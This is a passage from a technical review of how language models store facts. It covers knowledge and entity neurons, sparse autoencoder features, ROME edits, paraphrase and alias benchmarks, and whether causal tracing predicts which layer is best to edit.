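The fact counts as consistent when tested with two wordings and inconsistent with three, although the same two neurons appear every time. With nine wordings, its score matches the average for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b. That average could therefore occur even if a fifth of the neurons found for each prompt were common to all wordings of the fact. In real data, some of the other neurons would also recur by chance, which would raise the score.

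Errors in attribution also lower the overlap. A neuron that scores 21% of the maximum under one wording and 19% under another would fall on different sides of a 20% cutoff, even though its role has hardly changed. As with traced layers, interpreting the overlap requires baselines, such as the overlap between prompts about different facts and the overlap after a trivial change of wording.

Even if rewording a fact really changes which neurons the model uses, those neurons could still lie in the fairly stable region of layers that Benz and colleagues found, because a single layer has enough neurons for two wordings to use entirely different ones.

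### Keeping the neurons fixed

Another way to test stability is to find the neurons under one wording and measure their effect under another, without repeating the search. Yavuz did this with two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz recorded the values of 12 selected neurons on the simpler question about the main character and copied them into the model's run on the two-step question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, counting each question in each model separately, while copying the values of 12 random neurons did so in none.

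Yavuz then measured the effect of every possible subset of the 12 neurons. Ranked by effect, the subsets fell in almost the same order when the question was reworded, with median rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The 12 neurons had only a small effect on other questions, whereas the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment supplied much the same signal for every question.

This is consistent with the low overlap that Chen and colleagues found, because Yavuz shows that 12 neurons keep their relative importance when the wording changes, but not that a new search would choose the same 12. Redundancy could lead different searches to choose different neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. If a model has such substitutes, removing one neuron at a time has little effect, and small differences between prompts can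 determine which neurons score highest. Yavuz's experiments are small, with at most 11 questions per model, and cover only the last token of the prompt.

High overlap doesn't prove a shared factual mechanism either. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied Dai and colleagues' method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons each scored in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons adjust predictions in general rather than store facts. Such neurons would raise every fact's consistency score. The result covers one layer of one small model, and the low overlap between unrelated facts in BERT suggests that such neurons are less of a problem there.

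### Neurons that respond to an entity

The evidence for stable neurons is better at the subject's name. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one person, place or thing whatever the prompt asks about it. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After standardizing each activation against generic prompts to get a value $z$, they ranked the neurons by

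$$S = \frac{(\mathrm{mean}\ z)^2}{\mathrm{standard\ deviation\ of}\ z + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with values of 8 and 10 on two prompts scores about 81, while one with values of 3 and 15 has the same mean but scores only 13.5. They call the highest-scoring neuron an entity cell.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 well-known entities. Yona and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter by reversing the sign of their activation. Reversing the Barack Obama neuron at three times its normal strength lowered a normalized measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

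They also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the X token an average entity representation and activated the neuron found for the missing entity. The first token of the right answer was then among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. When they activated another entity's neuron instead, the rate was 1.8%. The 63.3% may be somewhat inflated because they chose the activation strength separately for each entity.

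Yona and colleagues repeated the search with altered names. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. Altering a name is a harder test than most paraphrasing because it changes the name's tokens. However, these examples come from three entities in the model with the clearest results. In four models from other families, the altered names led to exactly the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of cases.

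Some of these neurons may respond to the end of a name more than to the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, and so do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Since the search uses the last token of the name, a neuron that detects "Troy" would score well for both. Shared endings can't explain why "Paris" has the same neuron in different scripts, but they could explain some of the agreement between other variants. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, which makes individual results less reliable.

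A model can have entity neurons even if paraphrases of a fact share few knowledge neurons. In an autoregressive model, changing only the words after the subject leaves the entity neuron's activation at the subject unchanged, but it can change which neurons matter at the end of the prompt. A model could therefore identify the subject through a stable set of early neurons and extract the answer through neurons that vary with the wording. This would fit the three stages of recall that Geva and colleagues describe, but testing it would require measuring both kinds of neuron on the same paraphrases.

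### Features instead of neurons

Individual neurons may also be the wrong unit to compare. Many neurons respond to several unrelated facts, possibly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of neurons. A fact could then correspond to a stable pattern across many neurons, even if the few neurons that pass a cutoff change with the wording.

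Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to represent a model's activations using a few features from a very large set. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared these features with knowledge neurons on ParaRel facts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Removing the most active features after the MLP layers reduced the probability of the right answer by about 85%, almost twice the effect of removing knowledge neurons. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because removing a feature means replacing the model's activation with an imperfect reconstruction.

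Their erasure test is more directly relevant to paraphrases. They trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, each phrased six ways. They then erased facts by zeroing MLP weights chosen using either features or neurons. The models failed to answer reworded questions about 70% of the time with features, compared with about 25% with neurons. The feature method also left far more unrelated answers intact (about 70% against 20%), so greater damage to the model doesn't explain its advantage on paraphrases.

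Features may therefore capture more of what a fact's wordings have in common. But the models had just learned these facts in a fixed set of phrasings, and facts from ordinary pretraining may behave differently. Erasure can also succeed without the same features being active under every wording. Computing the consistency score for features and neurons on the same ParaRel prompts would test that directly.

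## What paraphrase tests of edited facts measure

Researchers have tested edited facts on reworded prompts far more often than they have compared traces across wordings. They edit a fact using one wording, then check whether the model gives the new answer under others. These tests measure whether an edit at one layer also changes the answers to other wordings, which can happen even when causal tracing finds different layers for those wordings. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues based on their traces, often does well on these tests, but that doesn't show that a fact has one location whatever the wording.

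### How ROME changes a fact

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. To make GPT-2 XL give Paris as the Space Needle's location, ROME computes a key for "Space Needle" and a value that leads to the answer "Paris", then changes $W$ so that it maps the key to the value. Meng and colleagues edit layer 17, where their average MLP trace peaks.

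The key is the pattern of activity in the middle of the MLP at the last subject token. Text before the subject changes this pattern, so ROME averages it over several random prefixes $x_j$ followed by the subject $s$:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Meng and colleagues describe 50 model-generated prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, although their implementation notes give 20 prefixes of 5 or 10 tokens. Their overall editing score combines success on the edited prompt, on paraphrases and on similar subjects that should not change. It fell from 89.2 to 86.1 without the prefixes and rose only to 89.3 when they added 50-token prefixes. These small differences suggest that the subject's key either varies little with the preceding text or doesn't need to match exactly.

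To find the value, ROME leaves the weights alone and searches for a vector $z$ that produces the new answer $o^*$ when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. The search minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

where $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, $p$ is the edit prompt and $p'$ is "Space Needle is a". The first term makes "Paris" likely. The second penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search uses only one wording of the relation, so ROME has no direct training on paraphrases.

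The best vector becomes $v_*$, and ROME inserts it with a single change to the weights:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and helps the update avoid disturbing other memories. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which gives it rank one. Multiplying the edited matrix by any key $k$ shows how the edit spreads:

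$$\hat W k = W k + \rho(k)\,(v_* - W k_*), \qquad \rho(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

For the averaged key, $\rho$ is 1 and the layer outputs exactly $v_*$. If the subject has $\rho = 0.9$ when different text precedes it, the layer adds 90% of the same change. For an unrelated subject with $\rho = 0.02$, it adds only 2%. In an autoregressive model, words after the subject can't affect $\rho$ at the subject.

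### The tests in zsRE and CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on two datasets. The first, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers. One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the answer 1958. It also includes the paraphrase "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" and an unrelated question used to check for side effects of the edit.

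Before any edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 22.2% of the questions and 21.3% of the paraphrases in 10,000 such records. ROME raised accuracy on the questions to 99.8%. It also did well on the paraphrases, but two editors trained on zsRE did better, the higher-scoring one reaching 99.3%.

CounterFact uses false answers so that a model can't pass just because the answer was already likely before the edit. Each of its 21,919 records has two paraphrases built from ParaRel templates. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, using the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". After the edit, the model should also complete "Gazi University is headquartered in" with Glasgow, but it should still complete "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in" with Ankara.

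Hase and colleagues point out that the paraphrases start with unrelated text, although the record Meng and colleagues print has none. This text changes the subject's state, so the test measures whether the edit still works with a somewhat different key. But the paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject's name, so CounterFact doesn't test aliases.

The table gives the original results, from 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. An edit succeeds if the new answer is more likely than the old one. The margin is the average difference between their probabilities, in percentage points.

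| Model | Success, edited prompt | Success, paraphrases | Margin, edited prompt | Margin, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | −4.8 | −5.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 97.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.4 | 74.1 |

Edits succeed almost as often on paraphrases as on the edited prompt, but in GPT-2 XL the margin between the probabilities of the new and original answers was about a third smaller on paraphrases. An edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the original, so "Glasgow" can succeed with a probability of 5% if "Ankara" has 4%.

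Hase and colleagues use a measure that reflects the size of the change. Their paraphrase score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the possible rise:

$$\frac{P_{\mathrm{after}}[o^*] - P_{\mathrm{before}}[o^*]}{1 - P_{\mathrm{before}}[o^*]}$$

If an edit raises the probability of "Glasgow" on a paraphrase from 0.02 to 0.30, the score is 0.28 / 0.98, or 0.29. The rewrite score is the same measure on the prompt used for the edit.

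### Newer models and stricter scoring

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, argue that the usual scoring makes edits look better than they are. One problem is teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts each token. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model that would have started with the wrong first name still gets credit for the surname. Evaluators also often cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides any errors that would have followed.

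Yang and colleagues compared this scoring with a realistic alternative. In the alternative, the model reads an instruction, writes its answer freely and stops by itself, and another language model judges the answer. They used a version of ROME that fixes an inconsistency in how the original code handles keys, and made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The table gives accuracy on up to 10,000 records per dataset.

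| Model | zsRE paraphrases, usual | zsRE paraphrases, realistic | CounterFact paraphrases, usual | CounterFact paraphrases, realistic | CounterFact edited prompt, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 81.1% | 65.6% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 83.6% |
| Mistral-7b | 71.7% | 57.3% | 46.6% | 48.8% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8b | 97.1% | 78.9% | 42.2% | 49.1% | 87.7% |

On CounterFact, the edits worked for more than 80% of the edited prompts but fewer than half of the paraphrases. Two of the three models did slightly better on paraphrases under the realistic scoring, so stricter scoring isn't the main reason. It explains part of the contrast with the original 96% to 99%, because the new answer now has to be the model's actual answer, not just more likely than the old one. But *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also required this and still found 86.6% on CounterFact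 paraphrases with GPT-J. ROME's edits may carry over to paraphrases less well in the newer models, though differences in implementation could also contribute.

Methods from 2026 show a similar gap. *KLOD* (2026) reports a test of freely generated answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 CounterFact edits. On a sample of 500 edits, the three strongest methods gave the new answer to at least 99.6% of the edited prompts, but to only 48.0% to 56.4% of the rephrasings. A stronger setting of one method raised the rate on rephrasings to 61.6%. None of these methods is ROME, so the gap isn't specific to ROME's rank-one update. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core part of its evaluation because, as Yang and colleagues also argue, one wrong token can make the rest of an answer wrong.

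A low score on a harder test doesn't always mean that an edit fails on paraphrases. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes paraphrases with aliases, reversed relations and questions that require several facts. After a ROME edit, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% on this mixture, compared with 51.8% before the edit. The edit seems not to have helped, but the average doesn't show how much of the low score came from the wording and how much from the extra reasoning.

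### Why an edit can work when the trace moves

Paraphrase tests support the claim that an edit made at one layer works across wordings. That claim can be true even if causal tracing would not select that layer for every wording.

For example, two of the Eiffel Tower prompts that Benz and colleagues traced in GPT-2 XL are identical through "Tower", but the largest effect was at layer 16 for one and layer 20 for the other. Suppose someone edits layer 17 so that the model places the tower in Rome. The edited layer receives the same key and adds the same change in both prompts. The model then processes the later words using a subject state that already favours "Rome", whichever layer has the largest effect in a trace.

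The third wording, which traced to layer 12, has different text before the subject ("You can find"), so its key differs somewhat. If $\rho$ is still 0.9, the layer adds 90% of the change, which may well be enough for the edit to work. The edit would then work for all three wordings, even though each traces to a different layer. Benz and colleagues only traced these prompts, so this is a prediction based on how ROME works.

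The prompt "Elon Musk was born in" traced to layer 7, but a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer from South Africa to Germany. Editing layer 7 gave similar results. This is only one prompt in one model, but it shows that an edit can work away from the traced layer.

The same example suggests that a model can process an edited fact differently from the original one. Benz and colleagues ranked the vocabulary at each layer. Before the edit, the first token related to South Africa ("Cape", probably from Cape Town) entered the top ten at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. ROME had optimized its value specifically to produce "Germany", whereas the original state had to support answers to many possible questions about Musk. The new answer may therefore override the old one without replacing whatever produced it. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026)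 argues more generally that tests of a model's text can't establish whether an edit has replaced the conflicting internal representations.

If edits generalize because the model uses the same subject state for many wordings, edits made at another token should generalize less well. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports relevant results on KEBench, a question-answering benchmark for edits. The table compares ROME edits at the last subject token with edits at the last token of the question.

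| Token edited | Original question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | 77.9% | 68.4% |
| Last token of the question | 44.1% | 23.6% |

Moving the edit from the subject to the end of the question made it less successful overall and more dependent on the wording. Accuracy on paraphrases was 88% of accuracy on the original questions when ROME made the edit at the subject, but 54% when it made the edit at the end. This fits the explanation, since the state at the end of a question depends on all of its words.

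Meng and colleagues found something similar when they compared fine-tuning attention weights in a late layer with editing an MLP at the subject. Both methods made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the prompt used for the edit. But when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model with edited attention called it a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. The position of an edit therefore matters, but good generalization from an edit at the subject token doesn't identify one layer, because a change made there in any of several layers can affect how the model processes later words.

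### When the subject has another name

Using another name for the subject makes a harder test because the new name can produce a very different key. According to the formula for $\rho$, an edit to "Muhammad Ali" should also change "Cassius Clay" if the two names have similar keys at the edited layer, but should have little effect on it if their keys are very different.

This failure could occur even if the traced layer stayed the same. Both names could trace to layer 17 but use different keys there, so an edit at that layer would change the answer for only one of them. Conversely, an edit can carry over even when the traced layer changes.

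The two best-known alias tests give very different results. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, took aliases from Wikidata. For example, after changing the sibling of Prince, they asked the model for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson. Accuracy was at least 86.8% for every combination of model, editing method and type of fact, and often 100%.

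Yao and colleagues replaced the subjects of zsRE questions with aliases or synonyms and found much lower accuracy for ROME:

| Model | Ordinary rephrasings | Subject replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 94.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 95.5% | 44.6% |

They conclude that ROME and several other methods adapt to one expression for the subject but don't generalize to the entity.

The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked on the original name and test questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. In GPT-2 XL, these filters kept 29% to 71% of the questions across all their tests, depending on the type of fact. Requiring a correct answer before the edit also removes aliases under which the model never knew the fact. If Yao and colleagues' test includes such aliases, some failures occur because the model lacked knowledge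 about the name, not because the edit was badly placed.

The aliases may matter even more. The prompts "The sibling of Prince is" and "The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is" are identical through "Prince", so the edited layer makes exactly the same change at that word in both, and later tokens can attend to it. An edit could therefore pass this test even if "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" had unrelated keys at their last tokens. "Cassius Clay" has no such overlap with "Muhammad Ali". Separating aliases that contain the edited name from those that don't would show how much of the high accuracy comes from this overlap.

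Later results confirm that the test is sensitive to the setup. *SUIT* (2025) reports alias accuracy for 100 single edits of facts about popular subjects, using Cohen and colleagues' benchmark. Two relatives of ROME, AlphaEdit and SUIT, scored 100%, but MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, scored only 13.1%. Cohen and colleagues had found 100% for MEMIT with GPT-2 XL on the same type of fact. In the newer test, when a relation had several correct answers for a subject, MEMIT preserved only 7.4% of the others, so its edits probably did wider damage than just missing the aliases. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still includes the alias test, with the same example of Prince.

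High alias accuracy can also come from an edit that is too broad. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the same layer that ROME edits and got 73.0% on replaced subjects in GPT-J, nearly twice ROME's score. But on CounterFact, it left only 1.0% of the answers for other subjects unchanged, compared with 93.6% for ROME. ROME faces the same trade-off through $\rho$, which should ideally be high for "Cassius Clay" and low for another boxer. But ROME has only one key for "Muhammad Ali" and no list of his other names.

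When a ROME edit made with one name for a subject fails with another name, the failure shows that the edit depends on a key computed from particular words. The model need not have stored the fact separately for each name before the edit. Both names might lead to the same fact through several layers, while the edit overrides it only for keys similar to the one it used.

### Does the edit change the fact?

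Soon after ROME appeared, critics objected that its edits attach to the tokens of a name and may leave the fact itself unchanged. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should arguably stop listing it among the sights in Paris. But a prompt asking for those sights doesn't include the tower's name, so nothing in it produces the edited key. In informal tests on GPT-2, an edit that changed what "cheese" comes from had no effect on the French word "fromage", but it sometimes changed the answers for particular kinds of cheese. The edit seemed to spread to names with similar internal states, whether or not they meant the same thing.

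Meng and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that ROME's edits work in one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. They also present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. Yao and colleagues' tests of reversed relations in GPT-J support the first point. ROME scored 46.4%, compared with 93.0% for putting the new fact and examples in the prompt.

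Cohen and colleagues tested a related case, in which a description such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" replaces the name "Prince". After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered 37.7% of these questions correctly, averaged over three types of fact, although it had answered all of them correctly before the edits. The low score could mean that the edit attached to the name "Prince", or that the model connects the description with Prince only after the edited layer, too late for the changed weights to supply the edited fact.

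An edit that fails to spread correctly can still disturb the model's answers to related questions, which complicates the idea that the old fact stays untouched. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures in GPT-2 XL, drawn from all their tests. The model gave its original answer in only 27% of them. In 31% it avoided answering, for example by calling the answer a mystery, and in 42% it gave a wrong object or unrelated text.

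Another reply is that "changing the fact" is underspecified. Someone who edits a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has not decided what should happen to the tower's history, or to the phrase "the famous tower in Paris". A model that fails a question about either may still be consistent with the edit. This reply doesn't apply to aliases. "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" name the same person, so they must have the same siblings however those other questions are settled.

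## Whether the traced layer predicts where edits succeed

An edit at one layer can work for several wordings whose traces peak at different layers, so it is unclear whether the traced layer helps predict where an edit will succeed. ROME is based on the assumption that it does, and edits the layer where the average MLP trace peaks.

To test whether tracing predicts where edits succeed, Meng and colleagues edited at various layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization to paraphrases and specificity (leaving other subjects unchanged) both peaked in the middle layers. Generalization peaked at the 18th layer, within the early site that their traces had found.

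But these are averages, and the average trace can peak at the best layer to edit even when the traces for individual facts don't. Suppose half of all facts trace to layer 14 and half to layer 20, while edits to every fact work best at layer 17. If the trace curves are broad, their average also peaks at layer 17, even though no individual trace does.

### The test on individual facts

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers in turn (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). For every fact and layer they recorded the rewrite score and the tracing effect, which is the share of the noise damage repaired by restoring the MLPs around that layer.

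At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, tracing effect and edit success had a correlation of −0.13. Facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also used regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. They conclude that causal tracing gives no insight into which MLP layer is best to edit.

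### What the 94.7% measures

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except 28. The other eight layers therefore hardly differ, and nearly all the variance between layers must come from layer 28. The size of the gap follows from the reported prediction errors, which imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.318. If one layer in nine scores lower than the rest by $d$, then

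$$\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\,d^2 \approx 0.947 \times 0.318^2, \qquad d \approx 0.98$$

So edits at layer 28 must have failed almost completely. They failed because ROME changes the MLP output at the last subject token, and no attention layer comes after layer 28 to carry that change to the end of the prompt. The 94.7% mostly reflects this one failure, so it doesn't show that the choice among the other eight layers matters much.

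If almost every edit at layer 6 scores about 0.99, there is little variation for tracing to explain. Paraphrase scores are a fairer test because they vary much more between facts edited at the same layer. The table shows the share of variance that each regression explained for ROME edits in GPT-J.

| Score predicted | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
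| Rewrite score, 74 facts with concentrated traces | 92.7% | 2.0% | 92.9% |
| Paraphrase score | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighbourhood score (similar subjects left unchanged) | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

For paraphrases, the edit layer left 72.1% of the variance in edit success unexplained. The tracing effect accounted for 2.4 points of that, or about 3%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.18 among facts edited at the same layer. Tracing explained little even with this much variance left, so the ceiling on rewrite scores can't be the main reason for its weak predictions.

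Even this small gain may not be evidence for tracing. The combined regression fits a separate slope for each layer, so the gain could arise because facts with large tracing effects are harder to edit. When Hase and colleagues averaged the three scores, the relationship with tracing effects was somewhat negative at most layers.

Other checks gave similar results. In GPT-2 XL, with edits at 14 layers and ten layers restored at a time, tracing again added very little to the prediction of edit success. On zsRE questions, layer alone explained 79.5% of the variance in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect alone explained 4.2%. Tracing effects measured only at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edit, had no positive correlation with edit success at any layer of GPT-J. Setting MLP outputs to zero in a clean run predicted edit success no better than restoring them in a noisy run. All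 of these results come from short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

The regressions also control for the layer but not for the fact. They test whether a fact with a large tracing effect at layer 9 is easier to edit there than other facts are. Someone editing a single fact needs to compare layers for that fact instead. If some facts are hard to edit at every layer, that could hide a relationship between tracing and the best layer for each fact.

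### Editing problems that resemble tracing

Causal tracing restores the right answer in a damaged run, whereas ROME installs a wrong answer in an intact one. Hase and colleagues suspected that this difference might explain the poor match, so they tried four other editing problems, using ROME, MEMIT (which spread each edit over five layers), and fine-tuning of one layer or five. For two of these methods, the table shows how much more of the variance in rewrite score, in percentage points, the tracing effect explains beyond what the layer alone explains. The examples use the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

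| Problem | Goal of the edit | Added, ROME | Added, fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely when the subject is noisy | 0.3 | 3.2 |

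The 3.2-point gain for fact forcing was the largest for any method and problem, and fine-tuning one layer gave a similar gain of 2.7 points. Hase and colleagues call even these gains small because the layer explains far more of the variance. But when they fine-tuned five layers, the layer left only 36.6% of the variance unexplained, so 3.2 points is about 9% of the remainder. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3 within a layer, which is modest but probably still too weak to use for choosing a layer.

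Fact amplification also raises the probability of "Spain", but it starts from a clean prompt, and there tracing added much less to the prediction of edit success. Hase and colleagues therefore attribute the relationship to the noise. Tracing seems to predict, to a limited extent, how well fine-tuning works in the same kind of damaged network that the trace measures, while ordinary edits have to work in an intact one. The results were similar whether the edit changed one layer or the five layers that the trace restored.

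### Whether unreliable traces could hide a relationship

Measurement error weakens correlations, so a noisy trace could make a useful method look useless. Classical test theory gives the size of this effect, known as attenuation. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences, not random error. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the tracing effect and the edit score, then

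$$r_{\mathrm{observed}} = r_{\mathrm{true}} \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

Moderate unreliability can't turn a strong relationship into a correlation near zero. If the tracing effect had a reliability of 0.5 and edit success a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × √0.45, or about 0.40. It would appear as 0.05 only if the tracing effect's reliability were below 0.01, which would make the tracing effect almost pure noise.

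Random error of this kind can't reverse the sign of a correlation either. With 652 facts, the 95% interval around −0.13 runs from about −0.2 to −0.05, entirely below zero.

A reliability of 0.9 may be too high for rewrite scores at layer 6, since those scores are nearly all the same. If their reliability were only 0.1, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.13. That would be hard to tell from zero in a small sample, but it would still be positive, and Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13.

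The tracing effect is probably also more reliable than the traced layer, which can jump between neighbouring layers when the curve has a flat top. Hase and colleagues used the effect at each edited layer, so such jumps would barely affect their correlations.

Changes in the trace across wordings can't explain the result for rewrite scores, because the trace and the score come from the same prompt. They could lower the correlation with paraphrase scores, where the trace comes from one wording and the score from others. If we again assume reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the observed correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.27. Traces that change with the wording could therefore hide a weak relationship between tracing and generalization, but probably not a strong one.

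### Why edits work away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing address different questions. Causal tracing shows where the model's states carry information about the answer, but changing the weights somewhere else could be a better way to alter that answer, so an accurate trace can still be a poor guide to editing.

They also propose that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. A large enough vector favouring "Rome" can outweigh whatever earlier and later layers add in favour of "Paris". This would explain why ROME succeeds across a wide range of layers.

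Hochman and colleagues offer a third explanation, redundancy. For 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B, they found a second set of layers, or path, that could also prepare the subject's vectors for the answer. These second paths were longer than the first ones and ended much later, on average at layer 13.9 in LLaMA and 18.1 in Qwen.

When Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other, at least one combination worked for 35.4% of the prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen. They suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary step in the computation, and that this step need not occur in the layer where a localization method places the fact.

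Their main caveat is that the model may not use the later paths in a normal run, since these could be leftovers from training. The search also wasn't exhaustive, so it may have missed some paths.

Redundancy alone doesn't explain why edits succeed. If a second path could still deliver the old answer, we might expect edits to a single layer to fail more often than they do. Hochman and colleagues didn't edit any weights, so they couldn't test this. Redundancy also doesn't explain late edits well. ROME worked at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J, but the subject's vectors in LLaMA were usually ready by about layer 5. If GPT-J is similar, few facts would have a necessary step as late as layer 25. Overriding explains these edits better, though redundancy helps explain why there may be no single layer for a trace to find.

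### Patching and steering outdated answers

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between locating an answer and changing it in newer models. The study used questions such as who currently leads a company or a country. It selected cases in which the model preferred the former office-holder, even though it preferred the newer one when the question included a date.

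To locate this preference, they copied the state at the last token of the dated question into the undated question, one layer at a time. At the best layer, this switched the model's preference to the newer answer in 72% to 85% of cases. To change the preference, they averaged the difference between dated and undated states at that layer and added the resulting vector to the model's state, which is called steering. They then added the same vector at an early layer, where copying the state had almost no effect. The table shows how often steering switched the preference on test questions about subjects they had not used to build the vector.

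| Model | Test cases | Best layer for copying | Steering there | Early layer | Steering at the early layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 32 | 23 | 46.9% | 2 | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39 | 23 | 53.8% | 2 | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 71 | 30 | 32.4% | 3 | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 | 31 | 35.6% | 3 | 35.6% |

Steering at the early layer worked at least as well in all four models, though the difference was statistically significant only in Mistral. Across the layers tested, the rank correlation between steering success and the effect of copying ranged from −0.67 to −0.98, so steering tended to work less well at layers where copying had a larger effect.

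This mismatch is more extreme than the one in GPT-J, but part of it follows from the design. In the first few layers, the last token's state contains little information about the answer, so copying it can't have much effect. In the last few layers, it contains most of what determines the prediction. Copying at this token should therefore favour late layers whatever the fact, while steering has no such constraint.

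The early-layer result also lacks an important control, because Hossain and colleagues compared their vector with random vectors of the same length only at the best layer for copying. A vector computed from late states may be very large relative to early ones, and it is unclear how often a random vector of that size would also switch the answer. Steering also changes the model's states temporarily, whereas ROME changes its weights. The results support the distinction between locating an answer and changing it, but they don't show where ROME would work best.

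### What a successful edit can prove

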